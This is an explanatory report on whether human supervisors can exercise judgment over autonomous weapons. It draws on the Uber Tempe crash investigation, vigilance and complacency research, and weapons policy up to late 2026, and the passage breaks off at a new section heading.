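# Failures of human supervision in driving and medicine, and what they show about supervising autonomous weapons

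## What a human supervisor is meant to do, and why cars and hospitals are cited

Human supervision of automation means that a person watches or checks a machine's work and corrects it when it goes wrong. Drivers supervise cars that steer themselves, and doctors supervise software that reads scans or checks prescriptions. Many governments and campaigners want similar supervision for autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without a person intervening in either step. Once someone switches such a weapon on, its sensors and a stored description of the target determine what it strikes. The operator may not know which target it will hit, or when or where, according to Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026). A remotely piloted drone whose crew picks the target is not an autonomous weapon, and a weapon can be autonomous without containing any AI.

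The supervisor's job is to supply something the weapon lacks, above all a judgment about whether a particular attack is permissible. Whether a person can do this is partly an empirical question, and much of the relevant data comes from driving and hospitals.

### Three supervisory jobs

In the simplest arrangement, which specialists call having a human "in the loop", the system proposes each action and a person must approve it before anything happens. For example, software marks a suspicious patch on a mammogram, and the clinic recalls the patient only if a radiologist agrees. Some countries have placed "sentry" guns that work this way along borders and perimeters. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the Geneva body that promotes the laws of war, explains in *Autonomy, artificial intelligence and robotics* (2019) that these guns pick out human targets by themselves but cannot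 fire until a person has verified the target and authorised the shot. Software that recommends an action for a person to accept or reject is called a decision-support system, and it is common in weapons. The ICRC cites a 2017 survey by a Stockholm research institute that found 154 weapon systems with some autonomy in targeting. Fifty of them used automatic target recognition only to advise an operator, and 49 met the ICRC's definition of an autonomous weapon.

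A supervisor "on the loop" watches a system that acts by itself unless the supervisor intervenes in time. Cars with partial driving automation (Level 2 on the industry's scale) steer and control their own speed, while the driver must watch the road throughout and be ready to overrule the car with the brake or the wheel. Air-defence systems have a comparable mode, in which they shoot down incoming missiles, rockets or aircraft unless the operator stops them. For this kind of supervision to work, according to the ICRC, the operator must understand the situation, have enough time to intervene, and have a working means of doing so, such as a communication link.

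The remaining job is taking over when the system fails. Someone with a veto only has to stop something, whereas someone who takes over has to do the task, often without preparation. In a car with conditional automation (Level 3), the driver may look away from the road until the car signals them to take over. Similarly, the operator of a loitering munition, a cross between a missile and a drone, might have to recognize that it has homed in on the wrong radar signal and divert it. In practice, one person often has several of these jobs. The operator in the Uber test car that killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, in 2018 had to both watch the road and take over if the system failed.

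A sentry gun that needs approval to fire won't fire if its operator falls asleep, but an air-defence system that fires unless vetoed will keep firing, and its owners can still describe it as supervised. Inattention is therefore most dangerous when the supervisor is on the loop. When the supervisor is in the loop, the greater danger is that they will approve everything.

### What an attacker has to decide

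International humanitarian law, the body of rules for conduct in war, places several duties on people who attack. *Meaningful Human Control in Weapon Systems* (Horowitz and Scharre, 2015) lists the main ones and notes that they apply to every weapon, autonomous or not. Three of them are directly relevant to supervision.

Distinction means telling combatants and military objects apart from civilians and civilian objects, and directing force only at military targets. Proportionality means refraining from an attack when the expected harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the military advantage the attacker expects. Precautions are feasible steps to spare civilians, such as verifying the target or choosing another hour or weapon. They include the duty to call off an attack once it becomes apparent that the target is not military or that the civilian harm would be excessive, which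 is set out in the 1977 Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions. This duty most closely fits the role of a supervisor with a veto.

Suppose software correctly identifies a truck as a rocket launcher. Before the strike, the crew parks the truck beside a clinic. The truck remains a military target, so the principle of distinction alone does not rule out the attack. Someone still has to decide whether destroying it now is worth the likely deaths in the clinic, and whether waiting an hour would avoid them. A computer might estimate the number of deaths, but judging whether that number is excessive means weighing lives against a military gain, and the two share no unit of measurement.

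Horowitz and Scharre treat this sort of weighing as a moral judgment as well as a legal one. They report that some people think humans should make it even if a machine could meet the legal standard, because machines are not moral agents and the laws of war bind humans, not machines. In this report, "real-time moral judgment" means a person's assessment, during an engagement, of whether the attack is permissible. Commanders make many moral judgments earlier, when they choose the weapon, the area and the permitted targets. A supervisor has a chance to respond to things nobody foresaw at that stage, such as the clinic.

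### Meaningful control and appropriate judgment

Two phrases dominate the policy debate. One of them, "meaningful human control", comes from Article 36, a British campaign group that first used it in a 2013 report on UK policy. A year later it became a major theme in United Nations talks. It roughly means that human involvement in an attack must be informed and effective rather than nominal. Its supporters disagree about its legal standing, and Horowitz and Scharre divide them into two schools. One treats it as a design principle that helps armed forces comply with existing law. The other wants to make it a new legal requirement, so a weapon that satisfied every existing rule would still be illegal without it.

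Their own account has three components:

- Operators make informed, conscious decisions about the use of weapons.
- They have enough information about the target, the weapon and the context to ensure that what they do is lawful.
- Designers and testers have made the weapon controllable, and its operators have had proper training.

Horowitz and Scharre also say that a fighter pilot has meaningful control when firing at an aircraft beyond visual range, even though the pilot may have only seconds to decide and knows about the target only through sensors and computers. If they are right, critics of supervision cannot show that control is nominal by pointing to haste alone or to reliance on machines alone. The pilot has, however, been flying the aircraft and following the engagement, while someone who has spent six uneventful hours in front of a screen may not have been following events.

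*DoD Directive 3000.09 Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), the Pentagon's main policy on the subject, uses a looser phrase. Designers must build autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons so that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", in the words of the U.S. Department of Defense announcement. The word "appropriate" sets no minimum. The duty also applies to the weapon's design, which must allow for judgment. On a natural reading, a commander could exercise that judgment once, at launch, without anyone approving each target. Human Rights Watch (2023) criticized the directive for keeping this ambiguity from the 2012 version it replaced instead of clearing it up.

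Scharre and Horowitz, who wrote the 2015 paper, both worked on the policy. Scharre (2023), who annotated the new text, had led the working group that drafted the original. Horowitz, the Pentagon official who presented the revision to reporters, told them that it "does not prohibit the development of any particular weapon system", according to Breaking Defense. The directive does contain some firmer requirements. One is that humans be able to intervene if a weapon starts to behave in unintended ways, according to the summary in AGORA's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")*, an entry in a database of AI policies. So the American rules already rely on people to take over from failing systems.

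### The rules in December 2026

The 2023 wording may change. In June 2026 President Trump signed the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which gave the defence secretary 90 days, until 3 September, to issue an update to the directive. No new text had been made public by December, and it is unclear whether the Pentagon has completed one, so the January 2023 version remains the latest public one. A week after the memorandum, Gallego (2026), a US senator, wrote to the Pentagon to ask what would replace the existing safeguards. He was worried that a revision might shorten testing or limit commanders' and operators' ability to exercise judgment over force. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, favours updating the definitions rather than completely rewriting them.

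A revision of American targeting doctrine, approved in April 2026 but not released to the public, shows more plainly how planners expect human supervision to change. Bloomberg reviewed it, and NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets* carried the report. The revision describes current practice as "human in the loop" and describes a future move to "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring". In the terms used above, humans would go from approving every action to watching with a veto. The revision also states that relying on AI alone raises serious moral and legal dilemmas. A Pentagon official replied that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions and that the department's AI does not select or strike targets autonomously. Both accounts can be true, because the passage on monitoring comes from a chapter about the future.

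International rules are less settled. States have discussed autonomous weapons for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty whose protocols restrict arms such as mines and blinding lasers. It has 128 parties and works by consensus, so a single state can block a proposal. Before the treaty's review conference in November 2026, a group of government experts agreed on elements of a possible instrument but left open whether it would be binding. According to Glavcom's *ШІ отримує більше свободи*, a Ukrainian summary of *Washington Post* reporting, the American and Russian delegations removed from the draft a requirement that a person verify AI-identified targets before a strike, on the last day of talks in September. The story relies on three unnamed sources who knew about closed meetings, so it deserves some caution.

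The conference ended in Geneva on 21 November. Its parties gave the expert group two years to develop an instrument and recommend whether it should become a binding protocol, as Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026) reported. About 100 countries wanted binding rules soon, while the United States, Russia and Israel opposed that approach, according to Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, said a binding treaty was still possible. The ICRC regretted a missed opportunity and pointed to an October resolution in which 163 states had called for negotiations. For now, the general laws of war apply to autonomous weapons, and no dedicated treaty specifies what a human supervisor must be able to do.

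### Why cars and hospitals come into it

There is little evidence from weapons on how well supervision works. Anews notes that public information often does not establish how far a person was involved in a given attack. Supervision on roads and in hospitals is far easier to study. Crash investigators publish their findings, researchers time drivers in simulators, and hospital computers log warnings together with what the doctor did next. The ICRC also looked to civilian automation in 2018, when it convened experts in robotics and AI to find lessons for the control of weapons. It concluded that supervision with the ability to intervene and deactivate was an absolute minimum and still "not a panacea". Its reasons included automation bias (the habit of following a machine's wrong advice or missing what it did not flag) and operators' poor grasp of the situation.

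The case against relying on supervisors can be put as an argument with three premises and a conclusion:

1. People who supervise reliable automation often fail, in known ways.
2. People who supervise weapons would work under the same conditions.
3. Moral judgment needs attention, time and independence from the machine's recommendation, and those failures remove them.
4. So the presence of a supervisor does not ensure that anyone exercises moral judgment over an attack.

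The first premise covers four kinds of failure. People's attention lapses after they have watched a system work for a long time without a fault. They are slow to take over, because someone who has not been doing a task needs time to understand the situation as well as to reach the controls. Users dismiss warnings, including important ones, after seeing too many that were false or trivial. Reviewers rubber-stamp recommendations without any independent check that could have led them to refuse.

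The second premise looks the easiest to challenge. Military operators have training that ordinary drivers lack, and commanders can limit where a weapon works and for how long. When the ICRC surveyed the field in 2019, most autonomous weapons attacked only objects, in places with few civilians, and for short periods. Proposals for better control try to change the supervisor's working conditions in similar ways. But an enemy has good reason to deceive the sensors and rush the operator, a problem few drivers or doctors face.

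The conclusion is only that a person's presence does not prove that the person exercised judgment. A government assumes that it does whenever it offers the human in the loop as sufficient proof that somebody weighed the attack. A supervisor who stopped one wrongful strike in five would still be well worth having, and such supervisors may exist.

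## The Uber crash in Tempe, second by second

At 9:58 p.m. on 18 March 2018, a Volvo SUV that Uber had converted to drive itself hit and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across North Mill Avenue in Tempe, Arizona. Rafaela Vasquez, an Uber employee, was in the driver's seat to supervise. Uber's procedures required her to watch the road and the driving system, keep her hands just above the wheel and her foot just above the brake, and take over in an emergency.

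The fullest account of the crash is *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), by the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the federal agency that investigates transport accidents. Its investigators had the car's data logs and video of the cabin, so they could match what the car was doing with where the operator was looking.

### The last six seconds

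The road was dry and had street lighting. The car had been driving itself for 19 minutes and was doing about 44 mph, just under the speed limit.

| Seconds before impact | Driving system | Operator |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | No detection yet | Looks down toward the bottom of the centre console |
| 5.6 | Radar detects Herzberg; software classifies her as a vehicle | Looking down |
| 5.2 | Lidar (laser ranging) registers an unknown object, which the software treats as stationary | Looking down |
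| 4.2 to 2.7 | Classification switches several times between "vehicle" and "other" | Looking down |
| 2.6 | Classification changes to "bicycle", first stationary, then travelling along the next lane | Looking down |
| 1.5 | Unknown object partly in the car's lane; software plans to steer around it | Looking down |
| 1.2 | Bicycle directly in the car's path; software recognises an emergency and holds back braking for one second | Looking down |
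| About 1 | Still holding back | Looks up at the road |
| 0.2 | Alarm sounds; software plans a gradual slowdown | Looking at the road |
| 0.02 | System disengages | Starts steering left |
| 0 | Impact at 39 mph | |

Vasquez braked 0.7 seconds after the impact.

The sensors detected Herzberg when the car was still about 350 feet away, but the software failed to work out where she was going. It forecast an object's path from where objects of that kind usually go and where this one had been so far. A vehicle in a traffic lane, for example, usually continues along the lane. But whenever the software changed an object's classification, it ignored the object's earlier positions. Herzberg was walking across the road the whole time, so each switch from "vehicle" to "other" or "bicycle" discarded the evidence of her movement. The software then treated her as either a stationary object or something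 moving along the next lane, and neither appeared to be in the car's way.

The automated driving system never classified Elaine Herzberg as a pedestrian. Uber also had not designed it to expect people to cross away from a crosswalk, so it could predict such a crossing only from the movement of someone it had continuously classified as a pedestrian. Uber expected its operators to deal with jaywalkers and trained them on a closed course with motorised dummies. Operators told investigators that they routinely met jaywalkers on test drives.

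After the crash, Uber changed the software so that it kept an object's tracking history when it reclassified the object. According to the NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report*, from the same investigation, Uber then ran the crash data through a newer version. The company said this version recognised Herzberg 4.5 seconds before the original impact and started braking more than 4 seconds before it.

### Why the car did not brake

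Uber defined an emergency as a situation that required braking harder than 0.71 g (about seven-tenths of the acceleration of gravity) or braking that built up faster than a set limit. When the software detected an emergency, the car took no action for one second, a delay Uber called "action suppression". During that second, the software checked whether the hazard was real and looked for another path, and the operator was supposed to take over if the hazard was real. The car gave no signal that the second had begun.

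Uber introduced the delay because the software sometimes detected hazards that did not exist, and the company did not want the car to manoeuvre violently for nothing. The worry was reasonable. Uber's test cars had 37 crashes and incidents in autonomous mode in the eighteen months or so before Tempe, and in 25 of them another vehicle hit the test car from behind, though the NTSB does not say how many followed sudden braking.

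The car's programmed response after that second is harder to defend. If braking within the limits could still prevent a collision, the car braked as hard as the limits allowed. If it couldn't, the car sounded an alarm and slowed gently. It would not brake hard just to make a collision less severe, so its response was weakest in the most serious emergencies.

A rough calculation from the recorded speeds puts the car about 73 feet from Herzberg when the software recognised the emergency. Tempe police calculated that the SUV could brake at 0.92 g on that road, and at that rate stopping from 43 mph takes about 68 feet. On paper, then, the car could have just stopped in time if it had been free to brake fully at once. But Uber limited braking to 0.71 g, at which the car needed about 88 feet. Uber also limited how fast braking could build up, so reaching 0.71 g took 1.4 seconds, longer than the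 car had left. Removing the one-second delay alone would therefore not have saved Herzberg. Uber later removed the delay, raised the build-up limit fourfold and allowed hard braking to make a crash less severe. It reported no increase in false alarms, although by then it was testing at no more than 25 mph.

To deal with the software's false alarms, Uber had held back the car's own braking, which left the operator as the main safeguard in a real emergency. Uber gave her no warning that it had done so. Earlier in the trip, Vasquez took manual control within about three seconds when the system announced that it was disengaging. In the emergency, the alarm sounded a fifth of a second before impact.

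### The operator's record

The car was moving for 31.5 minutes of the trip on public roads, and Vasquez spent 34% of that time looking down toward the bottom of the centre console. Her longest look down lasted 26.5 seconds, about 23 minutes before the crash and on the same stretch of North Mill Avenue. In the nearly three minutes before impact she looked down 23 times, and seven of those glances lasted at least three seconds.

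Cabin video shows Vasquez taking a phone from her backpack and putting it in the console about 15 minutes before the drive started. Records that police obtained from streaming companies show that her account streamed a television show throughout the trip. Uber banned phone use at the wheel and could fire operators for it. Vasquez told the NTSB that her own phone was in her purse and that she had been using the car's tablet, but the tablet's log shows no activity at the time.

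Marc Green, who has worked as an expert witness, gives another version in his essay *Death By Uber 4*. He reports that Vasquez said she was using Slack, a messaging app, to communicate with Uber's base as part of her job. The camera did not capture the phone, but the direction of her gaze and the streaming records together make a strong case that she was watching television.

The operator had completed three weeks of training, had never been reprimanded, and had earned a performance award for the last quarter of 2017. The NTSB found no sign of fatigue and ruled out a lack of training. It counted 73 runs she had completed on the same route in autonomous mode (Green says 72, because the crash came on the 73rd). The NTSB regarded her distraction as a typical effect of automation complacency, the tendency to check a system less because it rarely fails.

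### What Uber had taken away

Until the autumn of 2017, Uber put two people in each test car. One watched the road from the driver's seat while the other noted the system's mistakes on a laptop. Uber then installed a tablet that simplified the note-taking, and gave both jobs to the driver. This let the company run more cars, but the driver sometimes had to look away from the road to use the tablet. The NTSB saw the second person as another pair of eyes and as a reminder to the driver of what the job was. A colleague's presence would presumably also have discouraged the driver from streaming a television show.

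The Volvo had factory-fitted collision warning and automatic braking, both able to detect pedestrians. They switched off whenever Uber's system was driving, because the two sets of radar used the same frequencies and might have interfered with each other, and the brakes were not designed to prioritise between conflicting commands. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of Herzberg's movements. Its automatic braking avoided her in 17 and cut the impact speed to below 10 mph in the other three. The simulation assumed perfect sensors, and Volvo had an interest in the result. But Thatcham Research, a British organisation, re-created the crash on a closed course with a dummy, and the standard car either missed the dummy or slowed down substantially before hitting it. After the crash, Uber moved its radars to another frequency and ran both systems together.

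Uber also had a camera pointed at every operator. Supervisors rarely looked at the recordings, and usually only after someone had reported a problem. They still caught 18 operators breaking the phone rule between April 2017 and February 2018. Uber retrained nine and dismissed nine. The rate of violations is unknown because Uber did not record how many videos it had checked without finding anything, but the company knew before the crash that some of its operators were using phones in moving cars. Investigators found no evidence that anyone had reviewed Vasquez's recordings.

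Each of these decisions weakened a different backup and would have been less dangerous if the other backups had stayed in place. For instance, driving without Volvo's automatic braking was less risky with two people in the car, and a lone operator was safer if somebody checked the video. The company had no safety division to notice the combined effect of the decisions. Its head of operations also served as safety manager, but had no experience in safety management.

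### How much time an attentive operator had

The NTSB concluded that an attentive operator would have had 2 to 4 seconds to notice Herzberg and start responding. The 4 seconds run from the first radar detection, when she was 350 feet away. The car was then finishing a bend, where drivers usually watch their own lane, so even an attentive driver might have missed her. The 2 seconds run from when the car came out of the bend, 243 feet away from Herzberg, who was just entering the lane beside it.

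A car travelling at speed v and decelerating at rate a needs a distance of v²/2a to stop. The car was travelling at 44 mph, or 64.5 feet per second, and braking at 0.92 g slows a car by 29.6 feet per second every second. It therefore needed 64.5² ÷ (2 × 29.6), or about 70 feet, to stop. The rest of the distance was available for noticing and reacting.

| Starting point | Distance to Herzberg | Left after subtracting 70 feet | Time at 44 mph | NTSB's limit |
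|---|---|---|---|---|
| First radar detection | 350 feet | 280 feet | 4.3 seconds | 3.5 seconds |
| End of the bend | 243 feet | 173 feet | 2.7 seconds | 1.9 seconds |

The NTSB's limits are about 0.8 seconds shorter. They roughly match the time to impact minus the 2.1 seconds of braking. That method is too strict, because the time to impact assumes that the car keeps its speed, while a braking car covers only half as much ground in those 2.1 seconds. A fairer range is about 2.7 to 4.3 seconds. Both calculations assume full braking from the first instant, which is generous to the operator. But the car did not have to stop completely. In most of Volvo's simulated runs, slowing down gave Herzberg enough time to walk clear.

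Vasquez looked up about a second before impact. The car was about 60 feet from the point of impact and needed more than 65 feet to stop, so she could not have stopped it in time even by braking instantly. If Volvo's warning had been active, it would have sounded 2.5 seconds before impact, according to the simulation. She would then have had about 1.3 seconds to look up and start braking hard enough to stop in time.

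Four days after the crash, police put an officer with a bicycle near the spot at the same hour, and another officer driving the SUV could see her from 637 feet. But the driver was going 5 mph and watching for her colleague, so the test doesn't settle whether an attentive operator would have seen Herzberg in time. The NTSB's investigators judged the street lighting good enough and the real scene considerably brighter than the released video.

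Green disputes this, arguing that many normal drivers would have hit Herzberg, given the dim light, her dark clothes, a bicycle without side reflectors and an unlikely place to cross. In *Death By Uber 3*, he also objects that police relied on data from drivers of conventional cars, although people supervising automation respond more slowly. This objection is fair, and takeover studies are relevant to it.

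He concludes, however, that looking away "had no effect on the outcome", which is a stronger claim than the arithmetic supports. If an operator had started braking at full force three seconds after the bend, the car would have hit Herzberg at about 24 mph instead of 39, and people survive slower impacts far more often. Vasquez's inattention made no difference only if an attentive operator would have done almost nothing for more than three and a half seconds. Some operators might have reacted that slowly, particularly after 70 quiet runs, but it is much harder to believe that nearly all of them would have.

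### Charges, cause and blame

Whether the crash was avoidable also mattered to the criminal case. Green explains in *Death By Uber Part 2* that police set out to reconstruct the crash to answer this question because, in his view, a driver whose behaviour made no difference could not be charged. Prosecutors charged Vasquez with negligent homicide on 15 September 2020. The charge carried at least a year in prison, according to KTNV's *Backup driver in self-driving Uber that killed woman pleads guilty*.

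Instead of standing trial, she pleaded guilty to endangerment on 28 July 2023 and received three years of supervised probation, as Billeaud and Snow (2023) reported in *The backup driver in the 1st death by a fully autonomous car*. The offence was an "undesignated" felony, which a court could reclassify as a misdemeanor if she completed her probation. Uber had quickly settled with Herzberg's family, according to *Navigating Autonomous Vehicles Levels*, an article from the *Arizona State Law Journal*. Prosecutors had announced in 2019 that they saw no basis for criminal charges against the company.

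The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish uses the term "moral crumple zone" for cases in which the nearest human takes the blame for an automated system's failure despite having had little control over the system. Just as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside, the person absorbs blame that would otherwise fall on the system and the organisation behind it. The Tempe crash partly fits this description. Vasquez had no say in the braking delay, the disabled Volvo systems or the removal of the second operator, yet she was the only person prosecutors charged. But she had a working brake pedal, and would have had nearly three seconds to use it if she had been watching the road. She bore real responsibility for the crash, but she also took some of the blame that belonged to Uber.

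The NTSB's finding has the same imbalance. The agency said the "probable cause" was Vasquez's failure to monitor the road because she was distracted by her phone. It listed as contributing factors Uber's poor risk assessment, weak oversight and lack of measures against complacency, Arizona's insufficient oversight of testing, and Herzberg's decision to cross where she did while impaired by drugs. The agency does not assign fault, and the law keeps its reports out of civil suits for damages, but most readers will still take "probable cause" to mean the person to blame.

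Green asks why the NTSB ranked the factors this way after explaining at length that people are very poor at watching reliable automation. He suspects that investigators traditionally pick whatever came immediately before the accident. If so, he points out, they applied that tradition inconsistently, since Herzberg's step into the lane and the software's failure were just as immediate. The NTSB's report gives no criterion that would answer him. Uber also had months to prevent the crash, compared with Vasquez's seconds. The agency's own recommendations somewhat support Green's view, since all six went to organisations (the federal regulator, Arizona, a motor-vehicle association and Uber) and none was about operators trying harder.

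Some of his other arguments are weaker. He says Vasquez could expect the car to ask her to take over in good time, as a car with conditional automation should, but Uber's procedures told her to watch the road and intervene on her own initiative. He also treats her behaviour as the inevitable result of her circumstances. Attention does drift involuntarily, but setting up a phone before the drive is a choice, even if dozens of uneventful runs made it feel harmless. Uber caught other operators too, which suggests that the temptation was common but does not show that it was irresistible.

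Her choice to use the phone limits what we can learn from the crash about human supervision in general. The crash would be better evidence that people cannot do the job if she had been trying to watch and still missed Herzberg. The NTSB's report also does not count the times Uber's operators prevented a crash, so nobody can calculate from it how often supervision worked. The crash does show that an organisation can make a person its main safeguard, know that some of the people in that role are not watching, and keep counting them as a safeguard.

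Vasquez also had an easier decision to make than a weapon's supervisor would. Any driver who sees a pedestrian ahead knows to brake. A weapon's supervisor who looked up with a second left would have to work out what the weapon was about to hit and then judge whether it should, so the few seconds that would have been enough in Tempe might well be too few.

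## Why people stop watching an automated system that usually works

The Tempe crash doesn't show how well people watch when they are trying to. Psychologists began studying that question during the Second World War, when British aircrews used radar to search the Bay of Biscay for German submarines. Observers watched their screens for hours, waiting for a small blip. They had long training and obvious reasons to care, but they missed more blips the longer they watched, according to *Vigilance and Target Detection*, a research review written with tank crews in mind. The Royal Air Force asked the psychologist Norman Mackworth to study the problem.

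### The clock test

Mackworth had military personnel watch a clock-like device whose hand moved in single steps, and report its occasional double steps. Their accuracy fell by about 10 percent in the first half hour, then more slowly over the rest of the two-hour session. Noyes reports that they also took longer to respond. Psychologists call this decline in detection the "vigilance decrement", and many later experiments have reproduced it. The decline is usually complete within 20 to 35 minutes, and at least half of it comes in the first 15.

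Mackworth also looked for remedies. Shorter spells of work, breaks and feedback on performance all helped, as did amphetamines for a while. A telephone call in the middle of the watch could also restore performance. Urging people to be especially attentive had no effect, which is a problem for any organisation that relies on telling its supervisors to pay attention.

How well people keep watch depends heavily on the design of the task. They catch more signals when the signals are strong, last longer or arrive at regular intervals, and fewer when a signal could appear in several places. They also miss more, and usually get worse faster, when they have to inspect a rapid stream of harmless events between signals, even if the experimenter keeps the proportion of signals the same. On this evidence, an air-defence operator who must check every track on a crowded screen has a harder job than one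 with a few slow tracks.

### Failing to see and failing to report

A watcher can miss a signal because it looks no different from the background, or because they half-notice it and decide it is probably nothing. Signal detection theory separates these two failures. It assumes that every event gives the watcher some amount of evidence, that signals usually give more than harmless events do, and that the watcher reports a signal whenever the evidence exceeds a cutoff.

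Researchers estimate the watcher's ability and cutoff from two proportions. The hit rate, H, is the share of real signals that the watcher reports. The false-alarm rate, F, is the share of harmless events that the watcher wrongly reports. The function z converts a proportion into a number of standard deviations on a bell curve, so z(0.5) is 0 and z(0.84) is about 1. Then:

- Sensitivity: d′ = z(H) − z(F)
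- Criterion: c = −½[z(H) + z(F)]

A higher d′ means that the watcher is better at telling signals from harmless events. A higher c means that the watcher demands more evidence before reporting anything, and a c of zero favours neither answer. Here is an invented watch:

| | Start of watch | End of watch |
|---|---|---|
| Hit rate, H | 0.90 | 0.75 |
| False-alarm rate, F | 0.05 | 0.02 |
| z(H) | 1.28 | 0.67 |
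| z(F) | −1.64 | −2.05 |
| Sensitivity, d′ | 2.9 | 2.7 |
| Criterion, c | 0.2 | 0.7 |

By the end, the watcher misses 25 signals in 100 instead of 10, mostly because of a growing reluctance to report them rather than failing eyesight or fading attention. Sensitivity (d′) has barely changed. We can calculate how much each change contributes because the hit rate is the proportion whose z equals d′/2 − c. If only the criterion (c) had changed, the hit rate would have dropped from 90% to 78%, which is 12 of the 15 points lost. If only sensitivity had changed, it would have dropped to 88%.

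The psychologist Parasuraman concluded that a watcher's sensitivity (the ability to tell signals from non-signals) falls only when events come quickly and the watcher has to hold something in memory to judge them. Otherwise, the watcher's criterion (how much evidence they need before reporting a signal) shifts. *Computational Modeling Reveals Minimal Vigilance Changes in a Cognitive Monitoring Task*, by Gyles, Yamani and McCarley, cites a 1995 meta-analysis by See and colleagues as part of the evidence for this pattern. That meta-analysis also linked losses of sensitivity to fast and demanding tasks.

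Researchers still dispute how much of the decline in detection over time, called the vigilance decrement, comes from lost sensitivity and how much from a reduced willingness to respond. A review by MITRE, an American research organisation, describes an argument from the 1970s over whether the decrement was really a fall in sensitivity, measured as d′. *Target Probability, Response Demands, and the Vigilance Decrement* reports an experiment in which 56 people watched a stream of images and responded to any that stayed on screen for 1.2 seconds instead of 0.8. Over time, their sensitivity fell and their criterion rose, meaning they became less willing to respond. But *A hierarchical Bayesian analysis of psychometric curve changes in a vigilance task* warns that a shift in willingness to respond can look like a loss of sensitivity.

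The sensitivity measure d′ assumes that people always respond to what is in front of them, so it is misleading when their attention lapses and they guess. Researchers cannot separately estimate sensitivity, the cutoff for reporting a signal, lapses and guesses from just a hit rate and a false-alarm rate. Some therefore vary the strength of the signal and examine the whole curve of responses. Gyles and colleagues report that in such studies, changes in the cutoff account for most of the fall in detection.

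Watchers may be right to raise their criterion during a session. They often start out expecting more signals than they get, then learn how rare signals are. If a miss and a false alarm are equally bad, the best criterion is ln[(1 − p)/p] ÷ d′, where p is the proportion of events that are signals. For a watcher with the d′ from the start of the invented watch, and one signal in every hundred events, this is about 1.6. A fully alert person using that criterion would make the fewest possible errors but still miss more than half of the signals.

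The answer changes if misses are worse than false alarms. Suppose one attack in a hundred is wrongful, the supervisor can tell wrongful attacks from proper ones with the same d′, and commanders consider a wrongful strike 99 times as bad as a needless halt. The best criterion is then zero. The supervisor would stop 93% of the wrongful attacks, but would also halt seven or eight proper ones for each wrongful one. An armed force would have to tolerate those halts, because blaming the supervisor for them would teach the supervisor to raise the criterion again, however well they could tell the attacks apart.

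### Exhaustion or wandering thoughts

People who have just done a vigilance task typically rate it as mentally demanding on a standard workload questionnaire, as Grier (2003) points out. This conflicts with researchers' long-held assumption that attention fades because watching is so easy that people become drowsy and under-stimulated. Some researchers now think that watching uses up a limited supply of attention faster than the watcher can replenish it. Others think that the supply stays constant but people gradually direct more of it to their own thoughts, either by choice or because they lose control over where their attention goes.

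Grier, Warm and Dember tested a related idea, that watchers slip into a mindless routine. In one task, designed to encourage this, participants pressed a button for every harmless event and held back when they noticed a signal. Performance declined over time in both this task and the comparison task, and participants reported equally high workload and stress in the two. The researchers concluded that watching is better described as effortful than as mindless. Their result is less of a problem for the wandering-thoughts theory, because keeping one's mind on something dull may itself be hard work. People would then report a high workload whichever theory was right.

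Mackworth's telephone call is some evidence that watchers' thoughts wander. A call gives the watcher hardly any rest, so it should not restore exhausted attention, but a sudden interruption could easily bring drifting attention back. Exhaustion and wandering thoughts may well both play a part, and they need different remedies. Managers should shorten the watch if watching exhausts people, but if people's minds drift because nothing happens, a shorter watch will help only until the next dull stretch.

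### How large the decline is

Most experiments on vigilance use simple sensory signals, such as a slightly brighter light or a slightly longer tone. Gyles and colleagues built a task closer to the work of a supervisor, who more often has to interpret what is on the screen. Every 1.5 seconds, participants saw a column of four three-digit readings and judged whether the numbers came from a "signal" source or a "noise" source with a different average. One column in five came from the signal source.

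The researchers compared the first four minutes with the last four. By the end, participants' attention lapsed more often, and they were less likely to guess "signal" when it did. But when they were attentive, their judgments were more precise. These changes were modest and partly cancelled each other out, so participants' responses hardly changed. Other experiments with numbers or symbols have produced inconsistent results. In a 1984 experiment by Warm and colleagues, detection declined when participants applied a simple rule to pairs of digits and improved when they applied a more complicated one. Later researchers could not reproduce the improvement.

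People can monitor a system poorly without getting worse over time. In the 1960s, Adams and colleagues had people monitor between 6 and 36 sources at once, sometimes for hours, and found little or no decline in performance. But the participants missed many signals throughout. A commander who asked only whether operators get worse during a shift would overlook these misses.

Practice can also prevent the decline. Fisk and Schneider found that performance held steady once people had trained for several hundred trials and could respond automatically. Such training is a promising way to teach operators to recognise a radar return, but it doesn't help them decide whether the harm to civilians would be excessive, because an automatic response skips the weighing that this decision requires.

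None of these results gives a reliable figure for real supervision. Participants in the number task encountered about eight signals a minute, whereas the supervisor of a good automated system may wait months for a serious failure. When signals are very rare, people should need more evidence before they report one, but people outside the laboratory can move about, talk to colleagues and take breaks. A supervisor at a console could therefore lose more or less than Mackworth's 10 percent.

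### Learning that the machine doesn't need watching

The vigilance decrement develops during a single watch, and a break can largely undo it. Automation complacency, which the NTSB saw in the Tempe operator, can build up over months. A night's sleep does not remove it, so even a well-rested supervisor may fail to check the system from the start of a shift.

Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh demonstrated complacency in *Performance Consequences of Automation-Induced 'Complacency'* (1993). Volunteers flew a simple flight simulation while an automated system watched for malfunctions and missed some of them. The system's reliability stayed constant for some volunteers and alternated between higher and lower for others. Those with the constant system caught far fewer of the malfunctions it missed. The difference disappeared when monitoring was their only task, so complacency may depend on having something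 else to do. Complacency could be a sensible way to divide attention between a task that needs it and one that doesn't seem to.

Experience is a poor guide to rare failures, however. Suppose an automated car makes a dangerous mistake on one trip in 500. About 82% of drivers will complete their first 100 trips without seeing one (0.998^100 ≈ 0.82). These drivers have good personal evidence that the car is safe and no idea what its failure would look like. A more reliable car would leave even more drivers in this position.

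### Drivers with months of practice

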